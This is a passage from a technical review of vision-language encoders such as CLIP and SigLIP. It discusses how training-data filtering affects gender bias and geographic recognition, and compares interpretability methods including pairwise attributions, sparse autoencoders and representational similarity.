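| Gender gap, FairFace portraits | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Gender gap, UTKFace portraits | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Gender gap, MIAP everyday photographs | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| COCO, correct caption in the top five | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| COCO, correct image in the top five | 73.4 | 73.7 |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time and the other 31%. With balanced data, the split was about 65% to 35%. The data is the likely cause of the improvement because the loss and encoders were the same, although the paper gives only one result for each version.

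Most of the gap remained. Indirect associations between gender and occupation in the data could explain this. Balancing may also have left some direct pairings in place, because it relied on automatic labels and included the related concepts that had weakened its effect in the earlier models.

Retrieval did not get worse this time. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues credit the cleaner data and the improved SigLIP design. But the SigLIP runs also processed ten times as many examples as the earlier models, so the experiment does not show that the sigmoid loss keeps retrieval from getting worse. Gender-occupation associations did fall under the sigmoid loss, as they had in the CLIP models. The two sets of results use different measures, so we cannot tell whether balancing has a larger effect under one loss than the other.

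### English-only and global data

A language filter can change what a model recognises even if the filter's designers don't intend to affect any social group. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI. The first contained only pairs with English captions, as the original SigLIP's training data did. The second contained captions in all languages, and the third contained the same global images with every caption machine-translated into English. All the models had a ViT-B/16 image encoder, and each processed 10 billion examples. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the three models trained on each version.

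| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household objects in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| COCO, finding the image | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

The differences between the English-only and translated versions are statistically significant in every row. ImageNet and COCO consist mainly of Western pictures, so a developer who relied on them would choose the English-only data. The English-only model often mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. It labelled Tehran's Milad Tower as Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral as Montreal's Notre-Dame Basilica.

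Translation matters because the tests use English labels. The two global versions contain the same images, but translating the captions raised landmark accuracy by 3.3 points. The model trained on the original captions may have learned what a landmark looks like but connected it mainly with its name in another language.

The Dollar Street dataset also records each household's monthly income. With English-only data, accuracy was 29.9% for homes with incomes up to $200 and 62.4% for the highest-income homes. Using the translated global data narrowed this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. Accuracy rose most in regions such as Africa and South America and fell slightly in North America and Europe.

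To test the image encoder alone, Pouget's team froze it and trained a simple classifier on its vectors to predict which country a GeoDE picture came from. With 25 training pictures per country, the classifier was right 23.2% of the time for the English-only model, 37.1% for the global model and 36.5% for the translated one. The image vectors therefore carry more information about place when the model's training pictures come from more places. These gaps are much larger than those for naming objects, since a chair is usually recognisable even if the model can't tell where it was photographed.

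The order of training also matters. The team tried using English-only data for five-sixths of the training and translated global data for the rest.

| Training | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| English first, then global | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Global first, then English | 44.8% | 70.9% |
| Both mixed throughout | 46.4% | 70.3% |

The data used last in training had a strong influence, as it did on the preference for "man" or "woman" in Alabdulmohsin's experiments. Mixing global and English data nearly matched the English-only model's ImageNet score and improved landmark recognition. Pouget and colleagues recommend either mixing the two or training on global data first and English data last. Their main findings also held when they removed the 60% of pairs whose captions matched their images least.

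These experiments are matched comparisons of training data, all using the sigmoid loss. Pouget's team measured whether a model recognises things from different places, but did not test whether global data also weakens stereotypes about people.

### What the filters changed in SigLIP 2

For SigLIP 2, Tschannen and colleagues both included some non-English pages and applied the filtering techniques from Alabdulmohsin's study, which are meant to reduce unequal representation and associations with sensitive attributes. They report that the new data mixture improved fairness, but SigLIP 2 also differs from SigLIP in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much the filters contributed.

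An outside audit found that some stereotypes remained in SigLIP 2. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested SigLIP 2 and three other multilingual models in ten languages. They used FairFace and PATA, the two face datasets from their earlier audit of CLIP and OpenCLIP, with similar labels for crime, warmth and status. SigLIP 2 treated groups more evenly when assigning words for warmth and status, but it kept the crime associations found in English. These associations were stronger in Xhosa, a South African language with few captions online. SigLIP 2 also carried English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender, which the researchers attribute to the use of one text encoder for all languages.

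The audit's broader claim, that every multilingual model had a stronger gender skew than its English-only baseline, needs more caution. In an earlier version of the paper, which did not include SigLIP 2, Al Sahili and colleagues reported a skew of 2.58 for NLLB-CLIP in English. They described it in the text as a gender skew for crime, but listed it in one table as a gender skew for status and in another as a racial skew for crime. If the second table is right, NLLB-CLIP's gender skew for crime on those faces was only 0.07, well below the team's baseline of 0.23. The team also translated the labels with a language model and had only a few translations checked, so some differences between languages may come from the wording.

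The crime associations may have survived partly because of how the filters were designed. Alabdulmohsin's experiments balanced gender against occupations and related concepts, and Tschannen's team does not list crime words among the associations it tried to remove. Balancing "nurse" and "pilot" between men and women would not necessarily change which racial groups appear with "thief". The small amount of Xhosa data may also matter. All languages other than English share roughly a tenth of SigLIP 2's training pairs, and the few Xhosa captions among them may not be enough to change what the shared text encoder learned from English.

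## Which parts of an image raise the score

Researchers can divide a model's score for an image among the parts of that image. They can also break a model's vectors into recurring features and compare these between models. Both approaches show what is salient in more detail than changing the image and observing the output. However, the results depend heavily on the method, and few of the comparisons isolate the effect of the data or the loss.

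### Why one map per picture is not enough

An ordinary heatmap gives each region of an image a single number. This suits a classifier, whose only input is the image. CLIP and SigLIP also take a caption and multiply the image and caption vectors together, so a region's effect on the score depends on the caption's words. A single number per region adds up the effects for all the words, so it doesn't show which word each region matched.

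Suppose a picture of a cat and a ball has the caption "a cat and a ball". The table gives invented contributions to the score in two models.

| | Model A, "cat" | Model A, "ball" | Model B, "cat" | Model B, "ball" | Total in either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat region | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Ball region | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

Model A matches each word to the right object and model B swaps the two, but their heatmaps are identical. A heatmap over the words would not distinguish the models either, because each word contributes 0.09 in both. Scoring the picture against "a cat" alone would reveal model B's error, but it would explain the score of a different caption.

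Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) tested this problem on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. They joined four ImageNet photographs into one picture and wrote captions that named between one and four of the objects. They measured how much of each explanation had the right sign, which is positive between a word and the object it named and negative between a word and the other objects. Grad-ECLIP, a recent heatmap method, scored 0.68 when the caption named one object and 0.28 when it named four, where random values would score 0.25. Methods that divide the similarity score among pairs of words and patches scored between 0.81 and 0.92 with four objects.

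### Assigning the score to pairs of words and patches

One such method comes from Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*. "Second-order" means that it explains the score by pairs of inputs instead of single ones. The contribution of patch p and word w is

A(p, w) = u(p) · v(w),

where u(p) is what the patch adds to the image vector and v(w) is what the word adds to the text vector. For example, if a patch adds (0.3, 0.1) to a two-number image vector and a word adds (0.4, −0.2) to the text vector, the pair contributes 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.10.

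To find u(p), the method starts from a black image and moves to the real image in 50 equal steps. At each step it calculates how strongly the image vector responds to small changes in the patch. It then averages these responses and multiplies the result by the total change in the patch. The calculation for v(w) is the same, except that it starts from a caption made only of padding, the filler that brings short captions up to a fixed length.

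Apart from a small numerical error, the contributions of all the pairs add up to

s(picture, caption) − s(black, caption) − s(picture, padding) + s(black, padding).

This equals the score only if the last three terms are close to zero. If the black image already has a fair similarity to the caption, the method does not explain that part of the score.

A user can select a word and see its contributions to the score as a heatmap over the image. In one example from Moeller's team, a model trained on LAION gave the word "surfboard" a negative contribution in the region showing the surfboard. After further training on COCO's captioned photographs, the same region contributed strongly to the score.

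### How much of the score falls on the object

COCO includes boxes that people drew around objects, so Moeller's team could test whether a word's contributions fell on the object it names. They used about 3,500 picture-caption pairs from COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30k, a similar collection. The object had to appear only once in the picture, and its box had to be larger than one patch.

They calculated the share of a word's positive contributions that fell inside the box and took the median over all objects. They also counted how often the patch with the highest contribution was inside the box. They tested each model as released and again after training it for five passes through the relevant collection's training pictures. The table covers models with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, and all figures are percentages.

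| Corpus | COCO, share in box | After fine-tuning | COCO, top patch in box | After fine-tuning | Flickr30k, share in box | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's corpus | 72.3 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 82.9 | 64.4 | 73.4 |
| LAION | 49.4 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 83.2 | 38.2 | 54.6 |
| DFN | 46.5 | 71.4 | 54.3 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 53.1 |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 77.1 | 37.0 | 49.2 |
| CommonPool | 43.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 67.1 | 36.7 | 44.6 |
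| DataComp | 38.5 | 72.4 | 56.0 | 75.1 | 32.8 | 50.7 |

Fine-tuning matters more than the corpus among the five models other than OpenAI's, but generally not when the comparison includes OpenAI's model. Before fine-tuning, the five models differed by at most 10.9 points in their share on COCO, and each gained more than that from fine-tuning (13.3 to 33.9 points). OpenAI's model started 23 to 34 points ahead of them. MetaCLIP gained 13.3 points, less than half of its 28.1-point gap, and only DataComp's model overtook the unmodified OpenAI model, by 0.1 points. On Flickr30k, none of the fine-tuned models caught up with it.

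Fine-tuning used the same kind of contrastive loss as the original training, although with batches of only 64 pairs. Its effect therefore also comes mostly from the data, here a small set of pictures much like those in the test.

OpenAI's lead does not come from the architecture, since its ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 also had shares well above those of the ViT-B/16 models trained on other corpora (63.5% and 66.3% on COCO). OpenAI's corpus may not explain the whole lead either. MetaCLIP follows a reconstruction of OpenAI's data selection rule, yet its result is close to LAION's and far from OpenAI's. Moeller's team also loaded OpenAI's models from OpenAI's own library and the others from OpenCLIP, so implementation differences might contribute.

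LAION's models have a smaller share inside the box than OpenAI's, but they retrieve COCO pictures and captions more accurately, so a higher share does not mean better matching. LAION's models might use more of an object's surroundings, or the patches outside the box might carry information about the object. Schaffer's group found that background patches often score higher than the object itself in LAION's softmax models, which would fit the second explanation.

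The results also vary widely by object. In the LAION model, the average share inside the box was 92% for sheep and 7% for snowboards. Bears and elephants were also near the top, and mobile phones and baseball bats near the bottom. Fine-tuning helped most with horses, benches, giraffes, aeroplanes and clocks. Box size probably explains some of this variation, since contributions spread evenly over a picture would fall more often inside a large box. The breakdown by object covers only models trained on public corpora, so it does not show which objects account for OpenAI's lead.

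Models trained on different corpora failed for a similar reason. For each of the OpenAI, LAION and DFN models, Moeller's team examined about 200 cases in which less than a fifth of the contributions fell inside the box. About half of each model's cases came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. This is consistent with the classification errors caused by backgrounds and accompanying objects.

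The models can still tell many objects apart. In pictures with two named objects, the contribution between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the contribution between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. The team also replaced one object in each of 100 COCO captions with a plausible wrong one. The score fell for 95.2% of the pairs, and the contribution between the changed word and the original object's box fell too. This test is stronger evidence than a heatmap alone because the researchers changed the input and checked the result.

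### Disagreements between methods

The share of the score that falls inside the box depends on the method as much as on the model. For the same OpenAI ViT-B/16 on COCO, Moeller and colleagues report 72.3% with their own method, 38.6% with a simplified version of it, and 18.1% with one that directly multiplies the final vectors of patches and words. They take the higher figure as a sign of a better method, which assumes that the model relies on the object. If a model recognises a snowboard from the snow, an accurate heatmap should highlight the snow outside the box.

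Deletion tests avoid this assumption. If a heatmap is accurate, removing the patches it ranks highest should make the score fall quickly. Moeller's team did this with COCO pictures and measured the area under the score curve for OpenAI's CLIP, where a smaller area means a faster fall. Their method gave 16.33 and random removal gave 20.47, while the four other methods they tried did little or no better than random. However, pictures with missing patches look unlike anything in the training data, so the model may respond to them unusually.

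Baniecki and colleagues judged Moeller's method less favourably. They removed patches and words together, whereas Moeller's team had removed parts of one input and left the other whole. In the joint test, the method failed to rank the parts correctly. Baniecki's team suggests this is because the method covers only pairs of one word and one patch. A word or patch can also affect the score by itself, and two patches that show the same thing can be partly redundant.

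Their own method, FIxLIP, includes all these effects. It hides random sets of patches and words and records the score for each combination. It then fits the formula

score ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ,

where e₀ is a constant, the first sum covers the patches and words that remain visible and the second covers every pair of them. The two encoders work separately, so a thousand versions of the picture and a thousand versions of the caption give a million scores from only two thousand encodings. FIxLIP also gives more weight to versions with most parts visible, which reduces the problem of unnatural pictures without removing it.

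In one example, the strongest pair was the text piece "doll" and an image patch showing the printed word "dollar". The caption suited the picture, but part of its score came from a coincidence of spelling. A box test measures only where the contributions fall, so it might have missed this error. A patch inside the right box could still raise the score because of its colour, shape or any writing on it.

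Baniecki's team also used FIxLIP to compare models trained with different losses. At ViT-B/16, with four named objects in the joined pictures, the share of the explanation with the right sign was 0.82 for OpenAI's CLIP, 0.84 for SigLIP and 0.87 for SigLIP 2. With one named object, it was 0.81 for CLIP and 0.80 for SigLIP. These gaps are small compared with the variation between pictures. The models also differ in training data, and the results for the SigLIP models exclude captions with "goldfish" or "iPod" because the models' tokeniser splits those words. The comparison gives little reason to think that the sigmoid loss changes how well words match their objects.

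Moeller's heatmaps have an additional problem because each patch vector they score has already collected information from the rest of the picture. The method usually divides the score among the patch vectors in the second-to-last layer, since working from the pixels takes much more computation. A bright spot over a surfboard therefore means that the vector at that position mattered, but some of its information may have come from the sea around it. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge this, cite a proof that heatmap methods cannot in general show what would happen if a feature were different, and advise against treating their maps as guaranteed explanations.

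### Concepts shared by several models

A heatmap shows where a score comes from but does not name the feature responsible. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Dhimoïla's team used to study the modality gap, tries to identify features by building a dictionary of them. It approximates each vector a as

a ≈ Σ zₖ · dₖ,

where each dₖ is a learned direction, called a concept, and nearly all the weights zₖ are zero. Researchers name a concept by looking at the pictures in which its weight is high.

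If researchers train a separate dictionary for each model, concept 500 in one is unrelated to concept 500 in another. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues solved this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) by training one dictionary for three models. At each training step, they picked one model at random, turned its vectors into a set of weights, and used those weights to reconstruct all three models' vectors for the same pictures. This pushes each concept to have the same meaning in every model.

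The study compared SigLIP with DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions, and with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's category labels. It did not include CLIP or any other model trained with the softmax loss on image-caption pairs, so the results show how SigLIP differs from models trained without captions, but not how it differs from CLIP.

The dictionary had 6,144 concepts, and more than 1,000 were active about equally often in all three models. These included colours, dog faces and groups of animals. Other concepts were active almost entirely in one model. One SigLIP concept responded to the shape of a star and also to some or all of the letters in the word "star" on a bottle cap and a sign. Another responded to musical instruments and printed musical notes. DINOv2 had its own concepts for converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the corners of box-shaped objects.

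Thasarathan's team expected SigLIP to have concepts that combine words and shapes, because it learned to match pictures with text. A model can learn similar concepts without the sigmoid loss. OpenAI found a neuron in a softmax model that responded to both spiders and the written word "spider".

The dictionary also leaves out much of what the models encode. It reconstructed 77% of the variation in DINOv2's vectors but only 61% in SigLIP's. When the team trained a separate dictionary for SigLIP, only 23% of the shared concepts had a close match in it. A concept that seems missing from a model may therefore be in the part of its vectors that the dictionary did not capture.

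### Do the same concepts appear again?

*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a separate dictionary for each model to analyse the final image and text vectors of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. In every model, and under both losses, nearly all of the weight was on concepts that were active only for pictures or only for text. The dictionaries may have exaggerated this separation, because a sparse autoencoder keeps only the largest weights. If a concept has slightly lower weights for captions than for pictures, the autoencoder may discard the caption weights, and the concept will then appear to belong only to pictures.

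The team then checked whether the concepts depended on the random seed used to train a dictionary. They trained five dictionaries of 4,096 concepts on the same SigLIP 2 vectors and paired the concepts with the most similar directions across dictionaries. The average cosine similarity was 0.16 for all concepts, but 0.92 for the 512 most used, which carried about 99% of the weight.

Common concepts such as "red" and "two women" are fairly dependable, but rare ones such as "yaks" may appear in one dictionary and not in another. This complicates comparisons between corpora, which may differ most in their coverage of rare subjects. If a dictionary for one checkpoint has a concept for a rare bird and a dictionary for another does not, researchers would have to train several dictionaries for each checkpoint before attributing the difference to the corpus.

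Even two concepts with the same direction may not do the same thing, because they can be active in different parts of a picture. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by removing concepts. Li subtracted a concept from every patch vector in one layer, ran the rest of the image encoder and recorded the change in its output, δ. Li then did the same with the matching concept from another dictionary and recorded the change δ′. The two removals counted as equivalent if

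Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the first change.

In SigLIP, 41% of 2,560 matched pairs passed, compared with 12% in a middle layer of DINOv2 and 70% in a later layer with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches at random, so the dictionaries find some real structure. But only 211 of the 640 SigLIP concepts that Li sampled passed with their matches in all four of the other dictionaries, so removing a SigLIP concept may not have the same effect as removing its match from another dictionary.

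### Agreement on which images are alike

Researchers can also compare models without naming any concepts, by asking whether they treat the same pictures as similar. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, did this for 64 models and 23 sets of pictures. For each model, they calculated how similar every picture was to every other. They compared these results between two models with a measure called CKA, which runs from 0 to 1. With K and L as the two models' tables of similarities, each adjusted to have an average of zero, a common form of it is

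CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖),

the cosine similarity between the two tables.

The team mainly asked whether models that agree on one set of images also agree on another. For example, if SigLIP agrees more with OpenCLIP than with DINOv2 about flowers, is the same true for satellite images? Across all pairs of image sets, the average correlation was 0.76. The kind of training task affected this consistency more than architecture, model size or training data did. Models trained on images and text agreed most with one another, but the pattern of agreement was most consistent across image sets for models trained on images alone.

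The study puts all 14 image-text models in one category, so it does not separate the sigmoid loss from the softmax loss. Only one of the 14 is a SigLIP model. The study uses "objective" to mean the broad difference between learning from captions, from category labels or from images alone.

The study also doesn't fully separate the objective from the data. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and none of them were trained on ImageNet. In a smaller test, the team compared four older architectures trained on ImageNet with the same four trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. The models trained on scenes had a more consistent pattern of agreement. So the subject matter of the training images made a noticeable difference when the objective and architecture were fixed.

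The link between agreement and accuracy also depended on the dataset. Ciernik's team measured accuracy with a classifier trained on each model's image vectors. On most single-subject datasets, such as cars or flowers, models with similar vectors tended to have similar accuracy. The link was weakest on ImageNet, out of 23 datasets, and models with quite different vectors could be equally accurate there. Two checkpoints with almost the same ImageNet accuracy may therefore organise pictures differently.
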